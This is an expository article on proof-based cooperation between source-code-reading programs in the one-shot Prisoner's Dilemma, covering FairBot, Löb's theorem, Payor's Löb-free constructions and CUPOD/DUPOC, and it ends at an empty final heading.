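# Provability-Based Cooperation and the Choice of Counterfactual Condition

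## Agents that read each other's code and look for proofs

Provability-based cooperation lets two computer programs cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Each program reads the other's source code before it moves, and cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof of a suitable statement about how the two will behave. The simplest candidate is "my partner cooperates". Others contain an "if", such as "if I cooperate, my partner cooperates". James Payor presented several of these in a March 2023 forum post, *some constructions for proof based cooperation without loeb*, and doubted that the most obvious "if" was the right one. The choice between them depends on what an agent may suppose about its own action while it is still deciding.

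### The game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma two players, Alice and Bob, each choose once, and separately, whether to cooperate or defect. The forum exposition *Intuitive cooperation* gives the game convenient payoffs (Alice's come first in each cell):

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Alice defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Alice gains a point by defecting, whatever Bob does. She gets 3 instead of 2 if he cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if he defects. The same is true for Bob, so both defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 2 each if both had cooperated. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone.

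Some theorists have still argued for cooperation. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, trace one argument to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. It holds that two players who face the same problem and know each other to be rational will reach the same answer, so each should pick the answer that is better when both pick it. Douglas Hofstadter named this "superrationality". The argument depends heavily on the claim that the players think alike, and decision theorists have never agreed that this is enough to justify cooperating.

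In this setting, each player submits a program that receives the other player's source code as input. Bob's program can check Alice's code and respond to it, so a change in her program can change what his does. Moshe Tennenholtz studied this setting in 2004 and called a pair of programs a *program equilibrium* if neither player would earn more by submitting a different one. Two standard reference points are CooperateBot, which ignores its input and always cooperates, and DefectBot, which ignores its input and always defects. A pair of DefectBots is a program equilibrium, so mutual defection is still an equilibrium outcome, but it is no longer the only one.

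### Programs that cooperate with their copies

The oldest cooperative solution is a program that cooperates if its partner's source code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. R. Preston McAfee described such a program in 1984, as did J. V. Howard in 1988, and later authors call it CliqueBot. The comparison isn't circular, because a program can contain a description of its own text through a standard technique called quining. If Alice and Bob both submit the same CliqueBot, they cooperate and earn 2 each. If Bob switches to any other program, Alice's CliqueBot defects and Bob earns at most 1. The same is true for Alice, so neither can gain by switching and the pair is a program equilibrium.

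CliqueBot is also *unexploitable*, which Barasz and colleagues define as never cooperating with a partner that defects. It never ends up with the 0.

CliqueBot accepts too few partners. Two versions of it written in different programming languages defect against each other, even though they embody the same policy. A programmer can add a list of acceptable partners, but LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues object in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that the programmers of any two cooperating programs then have to anticipate each other explicitly. Exchanging source code was supposed to make such coordination before the game unnecessary.

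A better program would respond to what its partner does, regardless of how the partner's code is written. It could run that code to find out, but if Alice runs Bob's code to see whether he cooperates, and Bob's code runs Alice's, the computation never ends. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) describes programs that avoid this by skipping the simulation with some small probability, so that the chain eventually stops. Alternatively, a program can look for a proof of what its partner will do, without running the partner's code.

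### From programs to sentences

The agents look for proofs in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the whole numbers. PA's formulas are only about numbers, but Gödel's coding assigns a number to every formula, proof and program. A claim such as "this program, given that input, returns *cooperate*" can therefore be translated into a claim about numbers, which PA can express and sometimes prove.

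Let A be the sentence "Alice cooperates" and B the sentence "Bob cooperates". If A is false, Alice defects. Writers in this field often write loosely that "A tries to prove B", and a reader of Payor's post asked how a proposition could try to prove anything. Payor replied in the comments that Alice looks for the proof, and A only models her behaviour.

The "if" of these sentences is *material implication*, and its meaning is nothing more than this table:

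| A | B | A→B |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

In the last two rows, Alice defects, and A→B is true regardless of what Bob does or would have done had she cooperated. People who say "if I cooperate, so will you" usually mean something stronger.

Alice's behaviour depends on what she can prove, so we need a symbol for provability. We write □P for the sentence of arithmetic that expresses "P has a proof in PA", with no limit on the proof's length. Because □P is a sentence in PA's own language, PA can use it as a step in further proofs, including proofs about programs that search for proofs. PA ⊢ P, by contrast, is our own statement, made from outside PA, that PA proves P.

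The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists three principles that govern □, which go back to the logician Martin Löb:

- *Necessitation*: if PA ⊢ P, then PA ⊢ □P. Given an actual proof, PA can verify it line by line.
- *Distribution*: PA ⊢ □(P→Q) → (□P→□Q). A proof of P→Q and a proof of P combine into a proof of Q.
- *Positive introspection*: PA ⊢ □P → □□P. Whatever is provable is provably provable.

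Necessitation applies only to sentences that PA has proved. It doesn't make P→□P a law, since a sentence can be true without having a proof. Most mathematicians believe the converse, □P→P, which says that if PA proves P, then P is true. But by Löb's theorem, PA can prove □P→P only when it can prove P itself.

### Löb's theorem

In words: if PA proves "if P is provable, then P", then PA proves P outright. In symbols:

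If PA ⊢ □P→P, then PA ⊢ P.

The proof uses each of the three principles. Suppose PA ⊢ □P→P. Gödel's diagonal lemma, the general tool for building self-referring sentences, supplies a sentence S for which PA proves S ↔ (□S→P). Then:

1. PA ⊢ □S → □(□S→P), by necessitation and distribution applied to the definition of S.
2. PA ⊢ □S → (□□S→□P), by distribution again.
3. PA ⊢ □S → □□S, by positive introspection, and so PA ⊢ □S → □P.
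4. PA ⊢ □S → P, from line 3 and the supposition that □P→P.
5. Line 4 is precisely what S is equivalent to, so PA ⊢ S. Necessitation gives PA ⊢ □S, and line 4 then gives PA ⊢ P.

Let P be a contradiction, written ⊥. The sentence □⊥→⊥ is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA proves no contradiction, i.e. that PA is consistent. By Löb's theorem, if PA proved ¬□⊥, it would also prove ⊥. This gives Gödel's second incompleteness theorem: if PA is consistent, then PA does not prove ¬□⊥. Logicians often need ¬□⊥, so they add it to PA as an axiom. The resulting system is called PA+1.

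A commenter under *Intuitive cooperation* raised an objection that most newcomers share. He would never tell anyone that 2+2=3, so he can safely assert "if I tell you that 2+2=3, then 2+2=3", because the first part is false. Yet applying Löb's theorem to this assertion would mean he had claimed that 2+2=3. His logic is valid, and the corresponding sentence about PA is true if PA is consistent, but PA can't prove it. As another commenter replied, a classical system that proves any contradiction proves everything, so a proof that the system never proves 2+2=3 would be a proof of its own consistency. A person can assert one false thing without asserting all of them, so the first commenter can make his assertion without being committed to 2+2=3.

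We can also check claims about □ by drawing pictures. A *possible-world model* is a collection of worlds, each with its own list of true sentences, connected by arrows. A world "sees" the worlds its arrows point to, and □P holds at a world when P holds at every world it sees. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in the models that fit provability, a world also sees whatever is seen by the worlds it sees, and no chain of arrows goes on forever. Following the arrows therefore always leads to a dead end, a world that sees nothing. At a dead end, □P holds for every P, even ⊥, because the world sees no world where P is false. If P is false at the dead end itself, □P→P fails there, so □P→P is not a law. Krister Segerberg proved in 1971 that the formulas true at every world of every such model are exactly the theorems of provability logic, and Robert Solovay proved in 1976 that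 this logic captures everything PA can prove about □ in these terms.

### FairBot

Barasz and colleagues use this machinery to define an agent they call FairBot, which cooperates if and only if PA proves that its partner cooperates with it. If Alice is a FairBot, then

A ↔ □B.

The condition contains no "if" about Alice's own action. She asks one question, whether Bob provably cooperates, and acts on the answer.

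If Alice cooperates, PA has proved B. If PA is *sound*, meaning that it proves only true statements, then B is true and Bob cooperates. FairBot is therefore unexploitable.

It is harder to say what happens when Bob is a FairBot too, so that B ↔ □A. Alice waits for a proof about Bob, who waits for a proof about Alice. Both cooperating looks consistent, and so does both defecting, and on a first reading nothing gets the search started. Barasz and colleagues prove that the two cooperate, and they credit the result to an unpublished draft by Vladimir Slepnev:

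1. PA ⊢ □B→A and PA ⊢ □A→B, from reading the two programs.
2. PA ⊢ (□A∧□B) → (A∧B), by putting these together.
3. PA ⊢ □(A∧B) → (□A∧□B), since a proof of "both" yields a proof of each.
4. PA ⊢ □(A∧B) → (A∧B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. PA ⊢ A∧B, by Löb's theorem.

So a proof that Bob cooperates exists, Alice's search finds it, and she cooperates. Bob's search succeeds in the same way. Each earns 2.

FairBot's definition is a *two-way* condition, under which Alice cooperates if and only if she finds a proof of B. Line 1 needs only □B→A, the *one-way* condition that she cooperates if she finds the proof. She might then cooperate on other occasions too. Her safety comes from the other direction, A→□B, by which she cooperates only if she finds the proof.

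Possible-world models give the same result and show why A and B can't both defect. At a dead end, □A and □B hold automatically, so the two definitions make A and B true there. If only dead ends are accessible from a world, then A and B are true at every world accessible from it, so □A and □B hold there too, and therefore so do A and B. The same reasoning extends to every world in the model. Mutual defection would require A to be false at the dead ends, where □B is true, and FairBot's definition forbids that. The result depends on FairBot needing a proof in order to *cooperate*. If two programs instead defect if and only if they prove that the partner defects, the same five-line proof, with "defects" in place of "cooperates", shows that they defect against each other.

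The cooperative pair is stable because Bob cannot gain by replacing his FairBot with another program. To earn more than 2, he would have to defect while Alice cooperates, and she is unexploitable. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) make this argument for a FairBot with a limited proof search in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, and they have checked their theory in Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs. The bounded form of Löb's theorem in Andrew Critch's *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) implies that two such FairBots still cooperate if the search limit is high enough.

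FairBot cooperates with a wider range of partners than CliqueBot does, because nothing in the five lines depends on the programs having the same text. Two FairBots cooperate even if their programmers have never heard of each other and write in different languages. Barasz and colleagues point out that the two can even search for proofs in different formal systems, as long as the systems share a core that can carry out the argument above. For example, a FairBot that uses PA+1 cooperates with one that uses PA plus the axiom that PA is *inconsistent*.

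### FairBot against the simple programs

Suppose Bob is CooperateBot. PA proves B immediately, so Alice cooperates and gets 2, although she could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a defect in FairBot. They compare CooperateBot to a cold virus that happens not to have mutated into something worse, which nobody feels obliged to reward. Their remedy, PrudentBot, cooperates only if PA proves that the partner cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that the partner defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot is also unexploitable, cooperates with itself and with FairBot, and defects against CooperateBot to get 3.

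The second test needs the stronger system because of cases like FairBot against DefectBot. PA proves ¬B, because DefectBot's code returns *defect* on every input. Alice cooperates exactly when □B, and a proof of B would contradict the proof of ¬B, so A is equivalent to □⊥. If PA is consistent, Alice defects and gets 1. PA can't prove that she defects, because that would prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second theorem rules out, but PA+1 can. So an agent with predictable behaviour may still do something that PA does not prove it will do. If PrudentBot used PA for both tests, it would not cooperate even with itself.

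*Comparing Payor & Löb*, a forum post of November 2025, argues that cooperation based on Löb's theorem is fragile because whether two agents cooperate can depend on which of two equally trustworthy systems they reason in. This criticism applies somewhat to PrudentBot, but much less to a plain pair of FairBots, because their two systems need to have so little in common. The post mainly criticizes a more ambitious procedure, in which an agent looks for the best consequence it can prove for each available action.

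### What FairBot leaves out

FairBot is a strong starting point. It is safe from exploitation and can cooperate with agents whose code differs from its own. Its condition mentions only the partner, so it never has to reason from a possibly false assumption about itself. Given these advantages, it is reasonable to ask why anyone would want a more complicated condition.

The reason is that Bob cooperates because Alice provably does. A proof that he cooperates therefore has to go through a proof that she does, which is what she is trying to settle. Löb's theorem avoids this problem by establishing A and B together, without representing Alice as having a choice that Bob's choice follows. Yet Barasz and colleagues say that the essence of the problem lies in counterfactuals such as "what would they do if I did this", and FairBot's condition has no clause of that kind.

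An Alice who did reason that way would look for a link between her cooperation and Bob's, and cooperate if there was one. She would need an assumption to reason from, since she has not yet acted. She might assume that she cooperates, or that she *provably* cooperates, which is the only thing a partner like Bob responds to. Or she might make the assumption about a separate part of her program rather than about herself.

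## Cooperating on a proof of "if I cooperate, you cooperate"

Suppose Alice reads Bob's code and comes to a line where his move depends on what he can prove about hers. In a comment under Andrew Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, which prompted Payor's own post, Payor says that she should stop at this line rather than follow Bob's reasoning about her, which includes her reasoning about him, and so on without end. Her choice will determine what Bob finds when he thinks about her, so she can suppose he finds that she will cooperate and work out what he does next.

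Payor describes this as a kind of causal surgery. In causal modelling, you predict the effect of an intervention by setting one variable by hand and letting everything downstream of it respond. Here the variable is Bob's view of Alice, and setting it ends the regress. FairBot has no such step and waits for a proof about Bob, even if his code shows that he is waiting for a proof about FairBot. In later comments on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames*, Payor recalled being bothered that an agent could notice what its opponent was checking and still fail to take this shortcut: "That's a quantity directly under our control, why not counterfact on it?"

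The obvious way for Alice to express the supposition is A→B, "if Alice cooperates, then so does Bob". Payor calls this a "poor man's counterfactual". It is a poor substitute for a real counterfactual because a material implication is also true whenever Alice defects. But PA can express it, it links her action to Bob's, and it is enough to protect her from cooperating with a defector. Suppose she cooperates only when PA has proved A→B. If PA is sound, A→B is then true, so whenever she cooperates, Bob does too. She must therefore defect against DefectBot, which never cooperates.

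### The construction

The first construction in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* gives the two agents these rules:

A ↔ □(A→B)

B ← □A

Alice cooperates if and only if PA proves that her cooperation implies Bob's. Bob cooperates if PA proves that Alice does, and perhaps in other cases. Alice's rule refers to itself because it mentions her own cooperation, but quining handles this as it did for CliqueBot.

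Many Bobs satisfy the second rule, including FairBot and CooperateBot. A Bob who copies Alice's method and cooperates when PA proves B→A also satisfies it. Since A implies B→A, PA proves B→A whenever it proves A, so this Bob cooperates whenever A is provable.

The proof that Alice and Bob cooperate assumes that PA can verify both rules by reading the programs:

1. PA ⊢ A → □(A→B). This is the "only if" half of Alice's rule.
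2. PA ⊢ □(A→B) → □□(A→B), by positive introspection.
3. PA ⊢ □□(A→B) → □A. This is the "if" half of Alice's rule, □(A→B)→A, after necessitation and distribution.
4. PA ⊢ A → □A, by chaining lines 1 to 3.
5. PA ⊢ □A → B, which is Bob's rule.
6. PA ⊢ A → B, from lines 4 and 5.
7. PA ⊢ □(A→B), by necessitation.
8. PA ⊢ A, by the "if" half of Alice's rule.
9. PA ⊢ □A by necessitation, and so PA ⊢ B by Bob's rule.

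Suppose Alice cooperates. She does so only when she has a proof of A→B. If such a proof exists, PA can prove that it exists, and therefore that Alice cooperates. Bob cooperates when there is a proof that Alice does, so he cooperates. This argument is itself a proof of A→B, so Alice finds it and cooperates. Bob can then prove that she cooperates, so he cooperates too.

The important line is line 4, which shows that Alice cooperates only when her cooperation is provable, or in Payor's phrase, only in ways *legible* to Bob. The same holds with any sentence P in place of A→B. If Alice's rule is A↔□P, then A implies □P, □P implies □□P, and □□P implies □A. Her rule has to be two-way because the first step uses its "only if" half.

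The argument also needs positive introspection, as a model with two possible worlds shows. Each world has access only to the other. In the first, Alice cooperates and Bob defects. In the second, Bob cooperates and Alice defects. Both agents' rules hold at both worlds, including the "only if" half of Alice's, yet neither agent is guaranteed to cooperate. Positive introspection fails at the first world. □(A→B) is true there because A→B holds at the second world, but □□(A→B) is false there because A→B fails at the first world itself.

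PA satisfies positive introspection, so the model doesn't affect agents that reason in PA. But logicians also study provability without positive introspection, as in *Cyclic Henkin Logic*, and some arguments that avoid Löb's theorem need weaker assumptions. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* notes that Payor's lemma, a related result behind his next construction, uses only necessitation and distribution.

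### Dropping the "only if"

A two-way rule is a strong claim about a program, because verifying the "only if" half requires Bob to rule out every other route to cooperation in Alice's code. For the "if" half, he only has to find one part of the code that makes her cooperate once she has the proof. Payor's informal wording includes only the "if" half. When a reader asked what it meant for A to "try to prove" A→B, he answered that Alice is looking for the proof and that A follows from □(A→B).

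So consider the weaker pair of rules:

A ← □(A→B)

B ← □A

Alice still cooperates if she finds the proof, but she may now also cooperate for other reasons, perhaps because of some part of her code that Bob can't analyse. Line 1 of the proof therefore fails, and so does line 4, which depends on it. Lines 2, 3 and 5 still hold, and together they show that □(A→B) implies both A and B, so Alice and Bob still cooperate if a proof of A→B exists. But the argument that such a proof exists began by inferring from Alice's cooperation that she had found one, and that inference is no longer valid.

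Perhaps some cleverer argument would do the job. A second model shows that there is none, as long as we use only necessitation, distribution and positive introspection. It has two worlds, each of which sees both itself and the other:

| | A | B | A→B | □(A→B) | □A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **World 1** | true | false | false | false | false |
| **World 2** | false | false | true | false | false |

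□(A→B) is false at both worlds, because both see world 1, where A→B is false. Alice's rule applies only when □(A→B) is true, so it holds at both worlds. □A is also false at both, because both see world 2, where Alice defects, so Bob's rule holds too. All three principles hold in the model (positive introspection because a world sees whatever the worlds it sees can see). Anything that follows from the two rules by those principles must therefore be true at both worlds. Neither A nor B is true at both, so neither follows.

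At world 1, Alice cooperates without a proof, and Bob defects because he responds only to proofs. Alice's rule permits this, so PA's other principles can't exclude it, and the possibility alone makes A→B unprovable everywhere in the model. At world 2, Alice has no proof and no other reason to cooperate, so both defect. Under the two-way rule, world 1 could not occur, since A is true there and □(A→B) is false.

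Payor's post describes this flaw but doesn't give a model. He writes that we can't verify that Bob will cooperate whenever Alice does unless we know that she won't cooperate for illegible reasons. He concludes that A→B "isn't the right 'counterfactual'". If Alice is cooperating for a legible reason, it shouldn't matter that she could have done so for an illegible one. But A→B covers every way A could be true, including ways unrelated to the decision she is making. She only needs to know what Bob would do if she cooperated because of this proof.

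Payor has since become less sure which supposition is best. In the later comments he said that supposing someone can model the agent as acting is "a bit more brittle" than supposing that the relevant mechanism acts, and possibly a hack.

### The reply from Löb's theorem

There is a quick answer to this objection. PA also has Löb's theorem, and with it the one-way rules are enough:

1. PA ⊢ □(A∧B) → □A, and so PA ⊢ □(A∧B) → B, by Bob's rule.
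2. PA ⊢ □(A∧B) → □B, and □B → □(A→B), because a proof of B is easily extended to a proof of A→B. So PA ⊢ □(A∧B) → A, by Alice's one-way rule.
3. PA ⊢ □(A∧B) → (A∧B), from lines 1 and 2.
4. PA ⊢ A∧B, by Löb's theorem.

This is nearly the proof for two FairBots, and it doesn't use Alice's other possible reasons for cooperating. Once PA has proved A∧B, it has also proved A→B, so the proof Alice was looking for exists, and she cooperates for a legible reason.

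The two-world model can't be a model of provability in PA, because its arrows form a loop and never reach a dead end. At a dead end, □(A→B) and □A are both automatically true, so the one-way rules make Alice and Bob cooperate there. Their cooperation then spreads back through the model, as it did for two FairBots. The comments on *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* give the standard names for the two settings. GL is the logic that rules out infinite chains of arrows, and K4 is the weaker logic that allows them.

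Löb's theorem fails in the two-world model even though the three principles hold there, because its proof also needs a sentence S equivalent to □S→P, and no such sentence can exist in the model. Let P be A→B. At world 2, P is true, so S is true. At world 1, P is false, so S must be true exactly when □S is false. Since S is true at world 2, □S is false exactly when S is false at world 1. So S would be true at world 1 exactly when it is false there.

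This also explains why the proof for the two-way rule doesn't need Löb's theorem. Alice's rule, A↔□(A→B), is itself a self-referring equivalence that the proof can use. The one-way rule is only an implication, which a sentence can satisfy without referring to itself in any useful way, so the proof needs another source of self-reference.

The failure of the one-way rule therefore depends on reasoning without Löb's theorem. For agents that reason in PA, with no limit on the length of proofs, Payor's first construction works in either form against a suitable Bob. The "only if" half still protects Alice from being exploited by other partners. But she doesn't need it to cooperate with this Bob, and anyone who argues that A→B is the wrong condition has to explain why the agents shouldn't be allowed to use Löb's theorem.

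### Why do without Löb's theorem?

Payor gave his main reason in an aside under Critch's post. He wants each agent to work out correctly what its action would lead the other to do, notice that both could cooperate, and cooperate because it has chosen that outcome. He doesn't think a proof by Löb's theorem is a good model of this.

The two proofs above do differ in the way he has in mind. The nine-line proof assumes that Alice cooperates and follows the consequences to Bob, who sees that her cooperation is provable and so cooperates. A person weighing up an action might reason in that order. The proof by Löb's theorem assumes that there is a proof that both cooperate, and shows that such a proof would lead both to cooperate. It has no step that works out what would follow from Alice's action.

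Löb's theorem works equally well for outcomes that nobody wants, such as mutual defection between programs that defect when they find a proof of mutual defection. A commenter under *Comparing Payor & Löb* says that an agent that makes a bad P true merely because P is provable is following destiny instead of choosing it. On this view, an agent should endorse □P→P only when P is good.

That's a fair complaint about what the proof represents, but it is less clear that the Löb-free proof represents choice any better. Alice's search in the first construction is as mechanical as FairBot's, and the "if" in the sentence she proves is still material implication. Payor had also hoped to reach cases that Löb's theorem doesn't cover, but he noticed a difficulty while writing the post. At the end, he uses the same method to prove Löb's theorem itself, remarks that the core mechanism echoes the theorem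 more than he had thought, and says that his explanation of why the constructions would reach those cases no longer worked.

Other writers have more practical reasons. Critch counts about six lines of logic for a related Löb-free proof of group cooperation, against about eighteen for one that begins by proving Löb's theorem, though much of that saving disappears if you can cite the theorem without proving it. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* measures how many worlds deep you must look before mutual defection becomes contradictory. It finds that a close relative of the first construction takes two, which the author compares to imagining your opponent imagining you, and that FairBot takes four. He also sees the condition that separates GL from K4 as ruling things out because they would lead to an infinite regress, and he would rather avoid proofs that do this.

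Uncertainty may be the most important of these reasons. An agent that only assigns probabilities to mathematical claims, including claims about its own beliefs, can't simply adopt PA's theorems about □. *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* says that Löb's theorem is known to fail in theories of this kind. The forum's reference page *Payor's Lemma*, last edited in May 2026, gives simplicity and a possible probabilistic version as the two attractions of the Löb-free approach. Without Löb's theorem, the repair in the previous section is unavailable, and it matters again whether Alice might cooperate for a reason that Bob can't verify. But the first construction may not work for an uncertain agent either, because it relies on positive introspection, which such an agent may also lack.

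Payor has continued to think that the approach contains something important. In an edit to his post, he says that the constructions do seem "better-founded" than one based on Löb's theorem, but that he doesn't yet have a good account of why. He also says under Critch's post that he hasn't had much success in explaining what the important thing is.

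## Cooperation for reasons the partner cannot prove

Payor's objection to A→B depends on Alice having a reason to cooperate that Bob can't verify. Tangled code alone doesn't provide one if proofs may be of any length, because if Alice's program halts and returns *cooperate*, a step-by-step trace of the computation is a proof of A in PA. Her cooperation can be unprovable only if it depends on a search that never ends.

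Suppose Alice cooperates when she finds a proof of some sentence P. Her search stops at that proof, and Bob can repeat the search and find the same proof. This is positive introspection, □P→□□P, and it lets Bob prove that Alice cooperates.

Now suppose she cooperates when P has *no* proof. (This is an idealization, as is a FairBot without a search limit, because no real program can finish an infinite search.) To verify her cooperation, Bob needs a proof of ¬□P, but PA doesn't have one for any P. A contradiction proves everything, so PA ⊢ □⊥→□P, and therefore PA ⊢ ¬□P→¬□⊥. A proof of ¬□P would then give a proof that PA is consistent, which Gödel's second theorem rules out.

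### The benefit of the doubt

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, study an agent that cooperates for this kind of reason. They call it CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". It looks for a proof that its partner defects, defects if it finds one, and otherwise cooperates. Their version limits the length of proofs, but the version without a limit is easier to analyse.

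Let Alice be this unlimited CUPOD and Bob a FairBot:

A ↔ ¬□¬B

B ↔ □A

To find out what they do, we can reduce Alice's rule to a statement about PA's consistency:

1. PA ⊢ ¬□A → ¬□⊥, because a contradiction would prove A along with everything else.
2. PA ⊢ ¬B → ¬□⊥, from line 1 and Bob's rule.
3. PA ⊢ □¬B → □¬□⊥, by necessitation and distribution.
4. PA ⊢ □¬□⊥ → □⊥. This is Gödel's second theorem, which PA can prove about itself.
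5. PA ⊢ □⊥ → □¬B, again because a contradiction proves everything.
6. PA ⊢ □¬B ↔ □⊥, from lines 3 to 5, and so PA ⊢ A ↔ ¬□⊥ by Alice's rule.

Alice therefore cooperates if and only if PA is consistent. If PA is consistent, she cooperates but PA can't prove that she does, so Bob's search fails and he defects. She gets 0 and he gets 3.

Alice could prove that Bob defects only by proving that his search fails, and Bob could prove that Alice cooperates only by proving that her search fails. Neither proof exists, so Alice cooperates by default and Bob defects by default.

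If Bob reasoned in PA+1, which has PA's consistency as an axiom, he would cooperate with Alice and both would get 2. Lines 1 to 6 still hold, since PA+1 proves everything PA proves, and he can then derive A from line 6. But if Alice also moves her search to PA+1, her cooperation becomes equivalent to the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 can't prove, and Bob defects again. To cooperate, he has to reason in a stronger system than the one she searches. The complaint in *Comparing Payor & Löb* that cooperation shouldn't depend on which of two trusted systems an agent uses seems fair here.

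CUPOD also does badly against its own copy. Two CUPODs are the mirror image of two FairBots. Each defects if and only if it proves that the other will defect, so this time both searches succeed and both defect. Because CUPOD defects only when it has a proof, its partner can prove that it will defect, but not that it will cooperate.

The table compares what FairBot and CUPOD earn against four partners, with unlimited proofs:

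| Partner | FairBot earns | CUPOD earns |
|---|---|---|
| **CooperateBot** | 2 | 2 |
| **DefectBot** | 1 | 1 |
| **FairBot** | 2 | 0 |
| **CUPOD** | 3 | 1 |

CUPOD never does better than FairBot here, and against the two partners that search for proofs it does worse.

### When the searches have a limit

A limit on proof length ensures that both agents halt. The size of the limit matters even against DefectBot. Critch and colleagues point out that a CUPOD that reads only proofs of up to ten characters cooperates with DefectBot, because no proof of DefectBot's defection is that short. With a limit of a billion characters, CUPOD finds a proof and defects.

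At every limit, CUPOD never exploits its partner, meaning that it never defects against a partner that cooperates. It defects only on a proof that the partner defects, and the proof system is sound. FairBot with a limit, called DUPOC ("defect unless proof of cooperation"), is never exploited, because it cooperates only on a proof that its partner cooperates. For large enough limits, the bounded form of Löb's theorem implies that two CUPODs defect and two DUPOCs cooperate. Many readers had concluded that CUPOD would reach mutual cooperation more easily because it is the nicer of the two. When the DUPOC case was presented to about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty over several talks, about 95% guessed that the search would run out and the program would defect.

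They suggest that institutions about to open their inner workings to each other move to DUPOC-like policies first. If two institutions cooperate mainly because they don't understand each other well enough to predict defection, greater transparency can make a suspicion of defection self-fulfilling.

For CUPOD against DUPOC with the same limit, the result above, that DUPOC defects and CUPOD cooperates, is only a conjecture. The two programs look like mirror images, which suggests that they must choose opposite actions. Since DUPOC can't be exploited, it would have to be the one that defects. But the programs mirror each other only if the proof checker treats the two actions alike, and it might not. For instance, a proof about cooperation might be a little longer than the matching proof about defection.

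Duclaux and colleagues closed this gap by building a proof system with the symmetry they needed. It has one constant for each action, and an axiom under which one constant is 0 and the other 1, without fixing which is which. Swapping the constants throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length, so the mirror argument works, and the conjecture holds for their system at every limit. The general question is still open, because Critch and colleagues had asked about any system that meets a short list of efficiency conditions.

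With a limit, it becomes possible to prove that a search failed, because there are only finitely many proofs of up to k symbols and a long enough proof can check them all. Duclaux and colleagues use a contrary program to show that this longer proof can't always fit within the same limit k. The program looks for a proof, of at most k symbols, that it defects. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. If it found such a proof, it would cooperate, and the proof would be of something false. So it finds none and defects. Any proof of at most k symbols that this search failed would also prove that the program defects, so the program would have found it.

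They also describe a program that cooperates with everyone except CUPOD, which it recognizes by searching for a proof that its partner's code is CUPOD's. Against DUPOC, this search fails, so the program cooperates. Nobody knows whether DUPOC, with the same limit on proof length, can prove that the program will cooperate. Showing that it can would also require settling an open question about the minimum length of a proof that the system yields no contradiction within a given length. DUPOC might therefore defect against a program that cooperates with almost everyone, because that program's cooperation depends on a failed search.

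A similar question is open for limited searches when CUPOD plays Payor's first Alice, who cooperates if and only if she proves A→B. With unlimited searches, she defects and CUPOD cooperates. If PA were inconsistent, every search would succeed, so she would cooperate and CUPOD would defect. A proof of A→B would rule out that outcome and so prove that PA is consistent, which PA can't prove. To defect, CUPOD would have to prove that her search fails, which it can't do. For limited searches, Critch and colleagues exclude only the outcome in which CUPOD exploits her. Duclaux and colleagues reduce the choice among the other three outcomes to questions at least as hard as the question about consistency proofs.

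### Having a legible reason as well

FairBot's defection against CUPOD is hard to call unfair, because CUPOD has only one reason to cooperate and FairBot can't verify it. Payor's objection in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* concerns an agent that also has a legible reason, which he thinks should be enough.

We can test this by giving Alice one reason of each kind:

A ↔ □(A→B) ∨ ¬□⊥

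B ↔ □A

Alice cooperates if she proves A→B, and she also cooperates if PA is consistent. Bob is a FairBot. Then:

1. PA ⊢ □⊥ → □(A→B), because a contradiction proves everything, and so PA ⊢ □⊥ → A, by the first part of Alice's rule.
2. PA ⊢ ¬□⊥ → A, by the second part.
3. PA ⊢ A, since PA is either consistent or not.
4. PA ⊢ □A by necessitation, and so PA ⊢ B.

Alice and Bob both cooperate. Without the legible reason, Alice's rule would be A↔¬□⊥. She would still cooperate, but Bob couldn't prove it and would defect. Adding the legible reason doesn't change her action, but it lets Bob prove that she cooperates, which raises her payoff from 0 to 2. Payor's intuition is correct in this case.

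It is an easy case, though. Alice's two reasons happen to cover every possibility between them, so the proof never needs to look at Bob. A better test replaces ¬□⊥ with an arbitrary sentence R, about which Bob may know nothing at all:

A ↔ □(A→B) ∨ R

Alice still cooperates whenever she proves A→B. The earlier repair by Löb's theorem required only this, so she and FairBot cooperate whatever R is. For agents that don't use Löb's theorem, the two-world model from the previous section still applies, with R true at world 1 and false at world 2, so neither agent is guaranteed to cooperate.

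### What an extra reason costs

Alice still gets FairBot's cooperation when she adds the extra reason, but she can lose her protection against other partners. The two-way rule guarantees that Bob cooperates whenever she does. Once she can also cooperate because of R, this is guaranteed only when she has the proof. She is exploited exactly when R is true and Bob defects.

When R is the consistency of PA, every defector exploits her. Lines 1 to 3 above don't depend on who Bob is, so she cooperates with everyone, just as CooperateBot does, and gets 0 against DefectBot.

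A more cautious Alice might use CUPOD's reason as her extra one:

A ↔ □(A→B) ∨ ¬□¬B

Alice defects against DefectBot. PA proves ¬B, so she can't prove A→B without also proving that she defects, and that would make her cooperate, so the proof would be false. She cooperates with FairBot. But suppose Bob searches PA for a contradiction and cooperates only if he finds one. If PA is consistent, he defects, but PA can't prove that he does, so Alice cooperates and gets 0.

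Some extra reasons to cooperate are safe. If R is "PA+1 proves that Bob cooperates", and PA+1 is sound, then R is never true when Bob defects. So an agent can have several reasons to cooperate and still be unexploitable, as long as each guarantees the partner's cooperation. The one-way rule, □(A→B)→A, doesn't include this requirement, so Alice's designer has to check every other reason Alice might cooperate.

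### Partners that run the code

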